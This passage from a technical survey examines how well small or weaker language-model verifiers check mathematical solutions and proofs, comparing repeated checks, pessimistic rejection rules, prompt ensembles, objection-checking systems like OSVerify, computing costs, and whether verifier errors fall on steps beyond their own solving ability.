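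Longer reasoning explains only part of this. Most of the untrained 14B model's correct checks were under 3,000 tokens, while many of its wrong ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000, so training helped partly by teaching the model when to stop. Extra length was more useful after training. On 200 Omni-MATH problems, ThinkPRM benefited from prompts to recheck its work, while the untrained model's accuracy fell beyond 16,000 tokens.

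When ThinkPRM-1.5B guided a 3B policy through MATH problems, the policy scored about 5 points higher than with an ordinary PRM of the same size. Averaging four checks per step instead of one added another 5 points. ThinkPRM-14B chose among solutions by 14B and 32B policies. With the 32B policy, it beat the ordinary 14B PRM by 8 points on 86 graduate-level physics questions. For the 14B verifier, eight checks were hardly better than four. The policies in these experiments were at most about twice the verifier's size.

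Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, went a step further and let the verifier run code. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and a short program to test the step, runs the program, and then gives its verdict. QwQ-32B wrote the analyses for the 23,000 training examples, all based on MATH problems. To repeat a check, the researchers run the verifier eight times and average its scores for each step. These are the balanced F1 scores for first-error identification on ProcessBench:

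| Verifier | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

On the same test, GPT-4o scores 61.9 and the larger verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3. The 1.5B verifier outscores GPT-4o only with eight checks, and the 7B verifier also needs eight to outscore Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. A 7B verifier trained on the same data without any written reasoning scores 60.0, so for a 7B model, reasoning adds 15 points and repeated checks add another 5. Leaving the programs out of the eight checks lowers the score by only about one point.

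Repeated checks can make up for some difference in verifier size. GenPRM-7B with eight checks scores 3 points above GenPRM-32B with one, but GenPRM-1.5B with eight checks still scores 12 points below GenPRM-7B with one. Repetition helps GenPRM-7B more on harder problems, raising its score by 7 points on Omni-MATH and 2 points on GSM8K.

Neither team tested its verifiers on a frontier policy. Zhao and colleagues used 7B and 12B policies in their solution-selection tests, and the solutions in ProcessBench come from models with 1.5B to 72B parameters. Both teams also relied on a 32B reasoning model to write the training examples, so the small verifiers' performance depends partly on a larger model.

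### More reasoning or more votes?

Pandit and colleagues compared the effects of longer reasoning and repeated checks on Hard2Verify, where frontier models wrote the proofs. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased the step-level balanced F1 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9, and that of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6.

The smaller gpt-oss model can beat the larger one by 9 points if it reasons for longer. When both use the high setting, the larger model leads again, by 3.7 points instead of the earlier 1.8. GPT-5 gained about 9 points from longer reasoning, and even on its low setting it scored about 76, above both gpt-oss models on their high setting. Longer reasoning improved every verifier, but the small ones still scored below the large ones when both reasoned for longer.

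Pandit and colleagues tested repetition by collecting 32 short checks of each solution from gpt-oss-20B on its low setting. They drew between 4 and 16 of these at random, took the majority verdict on each step, and repeated the draw ten times. Majority voting scored about the same as a single short check, regardless of the number of votes, and far below one long check. They suggest that checking steps is naturally sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than combining several short checks.

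### Why a vote often changes nothing

A simpler explanation for the flat result is that a majority vote makes verdicts more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a verifier has a 70% chance of catching each step in one half of the wrong steps, and a 30% chance for each step in the other half. A single check catches 50% of wrong steps on average. A majority vote over 15 independent checks catches 95% of the first half but only 5% of the second, so the total is still 50%.

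Repeating a check can't remove an error that every run makes, just as it can't when majority vote is used to make training labels. Weak verifiers accept most wrong steps in frontier proofs, so a majority vote over repeated checks would correct few of their mistakes.

Eight checks probably helped GenPRM partly because of the task. To name the first error, a verifier must also accept every sound step before it, so one random mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Averaging eight independent checks removes nearly all such mistakes. In step-level scoring, each mistake counts only once, so voting helps less. ProcessBench is also easier, and a verifier that can do the mathematics is more likely to make errors that vary between runs, which averaging can reduce.

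### The price of requiring five passes

The alternative to a majority vote is to accept a solution only if it passes every check. If one check rejects 5% of correct solutions and the runs are independent, a correct solution passes all five checks with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the false rejection rate rises from 5% to about 23%. The rate would stay at 5% only if each check rejected about 1% of correct solutions.

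In return, the rule catches many more mistakes. If one check catches a flawed solution 30% of the time, five independent checks catch it 83% of the time. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 solutions and 600 are correct. A single check accepts 570 correct solutions and 280 flawed ones, so 67% of the accepted solutions are correct. Requiring a solution to pass all five checks leaves 464 correct and 67 flawed, so 87% of those accepted are correct.

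Real runs are not independent, which can weaken both effects. Suppose the verifier catches half of the flawed solutions 60% of the time and never catches the rest. One check still catches 30%, but five catch just under half, rather than the 83% expected if runs were independent. If the verifier rejects the same 5% of correct solutions on every run, five runs reject no more of them than one. How much the rule helps therefore depends on which errors the runs share, and a verifier's average accuracy doesn't measure that.

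### When one rejection is enough

Huang and colleagues tested this rule, which they call pessimistic verification. Their simplest version runs the same check on a whole proof several times and rejects the proof if any run finds a mistake. On 300 expert-graded, Olympiad-level proofs from IMO-GradingBench, its accuracy rose steadily with the number of runs, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed nearly flat.

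A second version, called progressive, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full proof in view. It stops as soon as it finds a mistake, so a proof with obvious errors needs few checks. With three rounds, it makes at most seven checks. On 1,000 proofs, progressive checking raised GPT-5-mini's whole-solution TNR from about 66% to 82%, while its TPR fell from 92% to 85%.

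The real fall in TPR may be smaller than the measured one, because some of the proofs that the graders marked correct contain mistakes. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections by hand. In ten of them, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, and in six it had found a minor one. Only four of the objections were nonsense.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, did much worse in the same review: 18 of its 20 false rejections were nonsense. An extra rejection therefore often points to a real problem when the verifier is strong, but usually doesn't when it is weak. This is a serious problem for making up for a small verifier by running it many times, because under the rule a single baseless objection is enough to reject a proof.

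### Twelve different checks

The errors that runs share may depend on the prompt as well as the model. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* with four open models (gpt-oss-20B and 120B, Qwen3.5-35B and 122B) and two frontier models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models judged whole Olympiad-level proofs written by language models, without a reference solution, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human graders' verdicts. On the two sets of proofs scored from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

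The open models were modestly less accurate than the frontier ones. Averaged over three sets of proofs and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models trailed further in consistency. When the researchers ran each check three times, the share of checks with three matching verdicts was up to 25 percentage points lower for the open models. Their lower accuracy came almost entirely from accepting flawed proofs. On average, their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher, while their false rejection rate was only 1.1 points higher.

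Prompt wording mattered a great deal, even for the best models. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step evaluation lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points because the model rejected so many correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues then asked whether the small models could not detect the errors or merely failed to check for them. They noticed two common failures in gpt-oss-120B. Sometimes it repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and then accepted the proof as if it had contained that argument.

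To find prompts that would prevent this, they had GPT-5-mini describe the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, using a correct solution and the grading guidelines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then rewrote the prompts repeatedly until, for nearly every flawed proof, at least one of them led gpt-oss-120B to the right error. One of the twelve resulting prompts makes use of the second failure by instructing the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairing.

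Together, the twelve prompts exposed 137 of the 140 errors, while the best single prompt exposed 108. The researchers scored the prompts on the same 140 proofs they had used to develop them, so new proofs would probably give a lower figure. The prompts are also too strict to use as they are. The strictest one wrongly rejects 37.3% of correct proofs, and rejecting every proof that fails any of the twelve checks would wrongly reject at least that many.

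The prompts also worked less well with Qwen3.5-35B, which rejected 90 of the 140 flawed proofs. In about 85% of those rejections, its objection matched the recorded error, so it found the right mistake in about 76 proofs, or 54% of the 140. Naik and colleagues conclude that small models have the mathematical ability to verify proofs and need only the right prompts to use it. Their evidence supports this for the gpt-oss models but much less clearly for Qwen3.5-35B.

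For practical use, they ran a second search for prompts that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting system makes twelve calls. Five repeat a general grading prompt, and the other seven each take a different approach, such as checking whether the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it cites. The system accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it.

This rule is stricter than a majority vote but more lenient than rejecting a proof after a single objection. Suppose each call has a 40% chance of catching a particular flaw, independently of the others. A majority of the twelve calls would reject the proof only 16% of the time, but the five-objection rule would reject it 56% of the time. If each call also has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, the rule will almost never reject one.

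On ProofBench, one of the three sets, the twelve calls raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. Its accuracy was then slightly higher than that of both frontier models, although they made only one call each. ProofBench is a fairer test than IMO-GradingBench, which supplied the 140 flawed proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with twelve calls still accepted 14% of flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting.

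The gain seems to come from the variety of the prompts. When the researchers ran the best single prompt twelve times, accuracy and consistency were both lower than with twelve different prompts, even at the most favourable voting threshold. Merging all twelve prompts into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Naik and colleagues explain that repeated runs of one prompt give closely related votes, while different prompts direct the model to different parts of the argument. Without extra reasoning, the twelve calls with different prompts also beat a single call on the high reasoning setting for every open model, except that gpt-oss-120B was more accurate with the single call.

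### Combining different models

Another way to avoid shared errors is to use several models. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built Weaver, which combines the scores of many reward models and language-model judges. A plain average would give a poor verifier as much influence as a good one, so Weaver weights each verifier's score according to its estimated accuracy. It estimates accuracy largely from how the verifiers agree and disagree, which reduces the need for labelled solutions.

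Weaver combines several verifiers to choose among whole solutions, so its results don't measure how well it checks individual steps. With Llama-3.3-70B as the policy and verifiers of 70B or less, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average across several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much stronger model, scored 86.7%. Some of the verifiers were about as large as the policy, so this is better evidence for combining imperfect verifiers than for replacing a large verifier with a small one.

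### Checking the objections

A weak verifier that can reject a proof over a single objection needs a way to discard baseless objections. OSVerify, the system presented in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), does this in two steps. A model looks for possible errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts of it. The same model then judges each proposed error separately 16 times, deciding each time whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the share of "serious" verdicts for its worst proposed error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if this score passes a threshold.

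OSVerify combines both of the earlier rules by taking a vote on each objection and rejecting the solution if any objection survives. Nie and colleagues argue that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120B's verdicts on whole solutions reached 0.68 on a standard measure of how well scores separate right from wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its verdicts on proposed errors reached 0.90.

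The team compared methods by how many flawed solutions they reject while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. These are the whole-solution TNRs, in percent, on Putnam competition problems, on Hard2Verify and on research-level problems:

| Model and method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
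| gpt-oss-120B, OSVerify with extra training | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, 16 votes | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

This experiment is closer to the real problem than most of the others, because frontier models wrote the flawed solutions in the first two sets and the team deliberately chose weaker models as verifiers. OSVerify beats voting in every column, though by only 3 points for GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify.

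Nie and colleagues also tried a pessimistic rule that rejected a solution if any of 16 checks rejected it. On the Putnam and research problems, the rule failed the test with either model because it rejected more than 10% of correct solutions. With GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, it stayed within that limit and rejected 82.9% of flawed solutions, the same share as the best voting threshold. Whether the rule is too strict can therefore depend on the kind of problem, even with the same model.

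The table probably overstates how well both OSVerify and voting perform, since the team picked the best threshold for each after seeing the results on the test solutions. In practice, a developer has to set the threshold in advance, and solutions to new problems may need a different one. The 5% limit is also coarse, because Hard2Verify has only about 42 fully correct solutions, and 5% of that is about two.

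A verifier could also get some Putnam verdicts right by recognizing the style, because the correct solutions in that set are official ones and the flawed ones come from language models. The extra training, which used other Putnam problems among its data, added 19 points there but nothing on Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the solutions. Nie and colleagues give a different reason for the Hard2Verify result. OSVerify was already rejecting nearly every solution in which it had proposed a real error, so judging the proposals better couldn't help.

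The method fails if the model never proposes the real error, because the second stage then has nothing to confirm. Checking smaller parts of the solution raised the TNR at first, but most of the gain came within two rounds of splitting. The team later used OSVerify to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, with frontier models in place of the weaker ones, and found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed.

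### Is the small verifier still cheaper?

A small verifier run several times can use more computing than a large one run once. If the checks are equally long, eight by GenPRM-7B take about as much computing as one by a 56B model. That is 75% more than one check by GenPRM-32B, and the eight checks score 3 points higher. Eight checks by GenPRM-1.5B take 70% more computing than one by GenPRM-7B and score 12 points lower.

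The comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is also less favourable to GenPRM-7B once computing is counted, because the 72B model only reads the solution while GenPRM-7B writes eight checks. GenPRM-7B uses more computing if each check is even slightly longer than the solution, which is likely when a check includes an analysis and a program for every step. The smaller model still needs less memory and can run its checks at the same time, so it may suit a developer who can't run a 72B model.

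Naik and colleagues don't report costs. Twelve calls to an open model save money over one call to the frontier model only if each costs less than a twelfth as much, which depends on current prices and on how long each model reasons.

OSVerify uses a lot of compute for a system built on a fairly small model. With gpt-oss-120B, it used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, almost half of them to judge proposed errors. Since gpt-oss-120B uses only about 5.1 billion parameters per token, this takes about as much compute as 14,000 tokens from a 70B model that uses all its parameters. A large reasoning model could write one long check with that much compute, and Nie and colleagues don't test whether that would work better. They do show that OSVerify makes better use of tokens than additional votes do. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, voting caught 41% of flawed solutions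 and OSVerify caught 86%.

Stopping checks early can save tokens. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro solve the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revise its proofs until they passed its own checks. With twelve repeated checks, it scored 17 points out of 42 and used 1.31 million tokens. With progressive checks, which stop at the first error, it scored 22 and used 985,000. Without any checking, it scored 13 and used 129,000, so even progressive checking took more than seven times as many tokens. The verifier here was as strong as the policy, and a weaker one might have rejected sound proofs and caused unnecessary revisions.

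The cost looks different if human experts review whatever the verifier accepts. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of reviews needed for each correct solution found:

reviews per correct solution = 1 + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR) / (p × TPR)

where p is the share of solutions that are correct. Suppose p is 10% and the TPR is 95%. With gpt-oss-120B's TNRs on the research problems, voting leads to about 7.1 reviews per correct solution and OSVerify to about 5.0. At 90 minutes a review, the average for the Hard2Verify annotators, that saves about three hours of expert time. It takes roughly two million tokens, if each solution costs as much to check as on Hard2Verify, and for many research groups that would be a good trade. Reinforcement learning offers no such saving, because no expert reads the thousands of solutions that a policy writes in training, and every one of them would need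 its own 187,000 tokens of checking.

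## Do verifiers fail mainly on steps they could not have produced themselves?

A more capable verifier is needed if a small one misses mistakes because it can't do the mathematics. If it can do the mathematics but still misses mistakes, better prompts or training may be enough. With Naik and colleagues' twelve prompts, for example, gpt-oss-120B found 137 of 140 errors. The evidence shows that verifiers do worse on problems they can't solve, but also that they often misjudge solutions to problems they can solve. Nearly all of this evidence concerns whole solutions, so it only partly answers the question about steps.

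### Failing more often and failing mainly

A verifier can fail more often on steps beyond its ability and still make most of its mistakes elsewhere. Suppose it judges 500 steps (these numbers are invented):

| | Steps | Misjudged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within its ability | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Beyond its ability | 100 | 40 | 40% |

This verifier is almost three times as likely to misjudge a step it couldn't have written as one it could have. But 60 of its 100 failures are on steps it could have written, because those steps are four times as common.

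If b is the share of steps beyond the verifier's ability, and e_b and e_w are its error rates beyond and within its ability, then

share of failures beyond its ability = b × e_b / (b × e_b + (1 − b) × e_w)

In the example, 0.08 / 0.20, or 40%, of the verifier's errors fall on steps it could not have produced. With the same two error rates, this share passes one half once more than about 27% of the steps are beyond the verifier, and it reaches 73% when half of them are. A stronger policy or a harder set of problems probably raises b, the fraction of steps beyond the verifier. Verifiers may therefore fail mainly on these steps when they are far weaker than the policy, but not when they are only slightly weaker.

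### What counts as being able to produce a wrong step

A verifier has the ability to produce a correct step if it could have written that step or an equally good one. For a wrong step, a better test is whether the verifier could have continued correctly from the same point, since making the same mistake wouldn't show ability. In the cable problem, the policy's third step priced two $10 services at $8. A verifier has the relevant ability if it would have priced them at $16, given the problem and the first two steps.

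A test of whether a model could have produced a step has to start before that step. Monte Carlo labels come from continuations that start after it, so a model can still succeed by repairing a mistake in the step. Conversely, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a step that merely restates the problem can earn a high score from a step verifier without making the solution more likely to succeed. The method therefore makes separate predictions of whether a step is correct and how likely the solution is to finish correctly.

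Most studies test whether the verifier can solve the whole problem, as a simpler stand-in for whether it could have produced each step. This can underestimate or overestimate its ability on a given step. A verifier that can't finish an Olympiad problem may still be able to do the algebra in the second step of a solution, while one that solves a geometry problem with coordinates may be unable to follow a proof that doesn't use them.

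### Harder problems bring more false rejections

Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models judge one another's solutions and sorted the problems into four equal groups by how often the models solved them. As the problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer of the correct solutions, in every model family and in all three subject areas. The share of incorrect solutions they rejected, the true negative rate (TNR), showed no clear trend.

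The researchers attribute this to verifiers often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the same colour, and the bags match if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3.

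Qwen2.5-3B, a small policy model, correctly solved a probability problem in which Bob returns a ball. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, accepted that Bob has six possible choices and that two of them work. It then claimed that Bob must return one particular ball, wrongly gave the answer as 1/5, and rejected the solution. On average, the fifteen models solved this problem in 7.5% of their attempts.

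Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 correct solutions from each difficulty group and had GPT-4.1-mini search GPT-4o's checks for mistakes GPT-4o made in its own solving. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems and in a smaller share on easier problems.

They call this a large driving factor, which seems fair, but GPT-4.1-mini found no solving mistake in about 61% of the false rejections on hard problems. It had the correct answer to work from but could still have missed subtle mistakes, so the true share with solving mistakes may be higher than measured. Even when a check did contain a mistake, the mistake didn't necessarily cause the rejection. The figure also covers only GPT-4o, which was a strong verifier compared with most of the policies it judged.

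Comparing answers may also explain why TNR doesn't fall on harder problems. A verifier that gets the wrong answer itself will still reject a wrong solution if the two answers differ. Suppose a verifier gets every three-option question in a set wrong and judges solutions only by comparing answers. It rejects every correct solution, and it rejects about half of the wrong ones because it picked the other wrong option. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why verifiers scored below 0.5 on hard problems that require reasoning about texts.

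With ten options, the same verifier would reject eight out of nine wrong solutions, and with open-ended answers it would reject nearly all of them. Its TNR would be very high even on problems it can't solve, so a high TNR on whole solutions is poor evidence that the verifier could follow the reasoning.

When two Qwen3 models used their long-reasoning mode, however, TNR did rise as the problems got easier. A verifier's ability may therefore matter more for catching mistakes when it reasons at length.

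### How many errors could inability explain?

Averaged over all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solve rate. When Zhou and colleagues split the problems by difficulty, this relationship was strongest for medium problems, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose a little with solve rate and then levelled off, while on hard problems in the other two subject areas it hardly rose.

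Their figures for mathematics allow a rough estimate of how many errors could be due to a verifier's inability to solve the problem itself. A verifier that judged perfectly whenever it could solve the problem and guessed whenever it couldn't would have a balanced accuracy of p + (1 − p)/2, where p is its solve rate. The table compares this with approximate measured values. The fifteen models solved the hard problems 20–30% of the time and the medium ones 40–50% of the time.

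| Problems | Verifier | Solve rate | Expected if only inability caused errors | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hard | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Medium | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Qwen2.5-72B's inability to solve hard problems could account for all of its errors on them. Qwen3-32B falls 25 points short of perfect accuracy on medium problems, and inability to solve them could account for only 10 of those points, so most of its errors there would be on problems it can solve. This fits the formula, in which a larger share of a verifier's failures fall on material beyond its ability as the amount of such material grows.

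The estimate assumes that a verifier does no worse than guessing on problems it can't solve. It also treats a solve rate of 0.8 as if the model always solved 80% of the problems and never solved the rest, but the model solves many problems on only some attempts. A match between the expected and measured values doesn't prove that inability caused the errors.

Inability to solve the problem can explain very little of why verifiers fail on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all of these problems, yet their balanced accuracy differs by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the two models differ in how well they spot the subtler mistakes of strong policies. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same weakness on the problem about the first six primes, where it worked out the right answer while judging one solution but accepted a wrong answer in another.

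### Wrong verdicts on questions the judge can answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected language models' answers to questions, some of them about finance, and labelled each answer correct or incorrect. According to Zhou and colleagues, they found that a judge's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question itself. This is evidence that judges fail more often on questions they cannot answer, but it does not show that most of their failures occur there, and it concerns whole answers rather than individual steps.

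*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often judges err on questions they can answer themselves. Several judges each picked the better of two responses to a question and also answered the question directly. Depending on the judge, it picked the wrong response on 14.9% to 35.2% of the questions it had answered correctly. Picking at random would be wrong 50% of the time.

In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-7B picked wrongly on 33.7% of the MATH problems it could solve and on 44.5% of the questions it could answer in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA figure is probably too high. Each question has four options, so a model can get about a quarter of them right by guessing, and those are counted as questions it could answer. Lucky guesses are rare on MATH, where the model has to produce the answer itself, so the 33.7% is stronger evidence that the model fails on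 problems it can solve.

Sun and colleagues attribute these errors to the model solving problems less well when it acts as a judge. They make the judge write its own solution before its verdict, and their training rewards correct solutions and correct verdicts equally. On questions that the judge could answer, this training cut the error rate by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% for training on verdicts alone. Accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. At least some failures on solvable questions therefore happened because the model did not use an ability it had.

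Prompting a verifier to solve each problem first may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-72B, its true negative rate still fell as the policies got stronger.

A judge's error rate on the questions it can answer doesn't show where most of its errors fall. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of the questions it can answer and on 50% of the rest. If it can answer 70% of the questions, 58% of its errors are on questions it can answer. If it can answer only 40%, the share drops to 29%.

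Sun and colleagues also gave the judges the correct answer, and every judge's accuracy rose to around 95%. They conclude that problem-solving ability limits judging. But the correct answer helps both a judge that couldn't have found it and one that could have but didn't attempt the problem, so this test can't distinguish between these cases.

A correct final answer is also of limited use for checking steps. In PRIME, every verifier had the correct answer, and gpt-oss-120B still accepted more than half of the solutions that reached it through a flawed derivation. To check the reasoning, a verifier needs a description of what is wrong with it. *AdvancedMathBench* gave gpt-oss-120B such a description, in the form of an expert's analysis of each proof, and had it decide whether other models' verdicts and reasons matched. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time, although it can prove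 almost none of the benchmark's harder problems itself.

### Verifying more steps than one gets right

When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own Hard2Verify solutions, they nearly always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues find in this some reason for optimism that verifiers can be weaker than the models they check.

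The comparison is weak evidence for that, because accepting every step already makes the two shares equal. If s is the share of steps that are correct, then

share judged correctly = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR

A verifier's accuracy exceeds s, the share of the solver's steps that are correct, whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Even a very poor verifier can do this. In Hard2Verify, 58.1% of steps are correct. Llama-3.3-70B accepts nine out of ten wrong steps, yet it judges 61.4% of all steps correctly. By this standard, it verifies steps better than the three frontier models produce them.

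Hard2Verify's strict labels make the two shares even harder to compare. Suppose a model makes a mistake in the third of ten steps, and the remaining seven depend on that step. The labels mark all eight steps wrong, so the model has written 20% of the steps correctly. If it later notices the mistake and rejects all eight, it judges 100% of the steps correctly. If it misses the mistake, it may judge only 20% correctly, so noticing one mistake can add eight correct judgments.

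Each of the three models checked its own work, so none was weaker than the policy. Their true negative rates (TNRs) are therefore more informative about mistakes that a model can't avoid than about weaker verifiers. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models, possibly because a model overlooks the kind of mistake it makes. But GPT-5 also had its lowest TNR on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot.

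Pandit and colleagues also noticed that the ranking of all the verifiers on this benchmark roughly follows their mathematical ability. They suggest that checking solutions to such problems may require some baseline ability to solve them. But they didn't measure each verifier's solve rate, and the models that are better at mathematics are mostly also newer and reason at length, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of solving ability.

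### Proving theorems and checking proofs

*AdvancedMathBench*, released in July 2026, measures both abilities on the same problems. Eleven models each tried to prove 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, four times per problem. They also judged 91 proofs of those problems by language models, about half of them valid. The verdicts cover whole proofs, and rejecting a flawed proof counts as correct only if the model's reasons match the experts' analysis. These are the results for six of the models, in percent:

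| Model | Proofs that succeeded | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.8 | 92.4 | 44.5 | 60.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

GPT-5.5 is the best prover but ranks only eighth of eleven as a verifier by balanced F1. GLM-5.2 is the best verifier, although it proved far fewer problems than GPT-5.5. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between proving and balanced F1 is 0.21, too low to distinguish from zero with so few models. Proving correlates much more strongly with TNR, at 0.78, and negatively with TPR, at −0.49.

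Better provers catch more flaws, as we would expect if checking a proof takes some of the same skill as writing one. They also tend to reject more valid proofs. On the full benchmark of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95, and the researchers attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error. GPT-5.5 can prove most of the theorems, so it isn't making these mistakes because the mathematics is too hard for it.

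At the other extreme, gpt-oss-120B succeeded in about 7 of its 124 attempts, so it never proved at least 24 of the 31 problems. It still rejected almost a third of the flawed proofs for the right reason. Some of these were probably for problems it couldn't prove, since a flaw can be local and much easier to spot than a complete proof is to write. But because it can't reliably prove most of the problems, nearly all its failures must also be on problems it can't reliably prove. It therefore does fail mainly on what it couldn't have produced, but for a verifier that can prove so few of the problems, this does little to explain why it fails.

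On the full benchmark, counting a rejection as correct only when it gives the right reason lowers the models' TNR by 12.3 points on average and their balanced F1 by 9 points. GPT-5.5's TNR drops from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its rejections of flawed proofs rested on a wrong or incomplete explanation of the flaw. Recording only the verdict would count all of these as successes and would overstate how often verifiers follow proofs that they couldn't have written.

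The researchers also compared the mistakes GPT-5.5 makes with those it misses. Faulty reasoning or missing parts of the argument accounted for only 30% of its own failed proofs. More often, it chose the wrong approach or misread the problem. But of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted, 88% had faulty reasoning or missing parts. The researchers conclude that a model able to avoid an error can't necessarily detect it in someone else's proof.

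These percentages don't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. Several models wrote the flawed proofs, and weaker models make many more reasoning errors. Of the failed proofs by the other model in this comparison, the 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2-Preview, 56% had faulty reasoning or missing parts. So even a verifier that missed every kind of error equally often would miss many of this kind. To support the conclusion, we would need to know what share of each kind of error GPT-5.5 caught.

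### Steps that depend on knowledge

Whether a verifier's own solving ability matters may depend on what a step requires. Lu and colleagues compared how well models solve nine kinds of task with how well they verify answers to them. Relative to solving, verification was most accurate on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME, and these tasks also gave larger verifier gains. (In 3SAT, a solver chooses true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds.) Verification was less accurate relative to solving on commonsense questions and on tests of science and social science.

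The researchers point out that Sudoku and 3SAT are slow to solve but quick to check, whereas confirming a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it. They say there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product either. Freivalds' algorithm is a shortcut for large matrices, but on a three-by-three product it takes 27 multiplications, as many as the schoolbook method. Even when a shortcut exists, it helps only if the verifier thinks of using it.

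These are verdicts on final answers, but a proof contains steps of both kinds. If the pattern carries over to individual steps, a verifier that fails on a step citing a theorem or a convention should usually be unable to produce that step itself. More of its failures on algebra should be on steps it could have produced, where a more careful check could have prevented the mistake.

A small test on research-level mathematics fits the first half of this prediction. Yifeng Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 proofs that experts had judged, ten of them flawed. A language model that assessed each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed looked rigorous but contained false mathematics from areas the model didn't know well.

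Yifeng Sun then required the model to write out a detailed derivation of each step before accepting it. The model had to separate facts taken from the proof, outside facts and routine manipulations, and had to prove or cite every outside fact. With this method it rejected all ten flawed proofs but failed to accept three of the eleven valid ones.

Those three failures also came from missing knowledge. In one, the proof concerned a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group (a continuous group of symmetries). Specialists take for granted that such a subgroup is linear, meaning that matrices can represent its elements. The model followed the general definition, which doesn't guarantee linearity, so it couldn't complete the derivation.

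This method comes close to testing whether the verifier could have produced each step. If the verifier can't derive a step, the step remains unresolved, and the system rejects the proof after five further attempts without progress. Lack of ability therefore leads to false rejections, whereas with the simpler prompt it led to false acceptances. This is an improvement for anyone who mainly wants to avoid accepting flawed proofs. The evidence is only suggestive of how verifiers usually fail, because it consists of two errors by one method and three by the other, all explained by the method's own author.

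### An experiment that would answer the question

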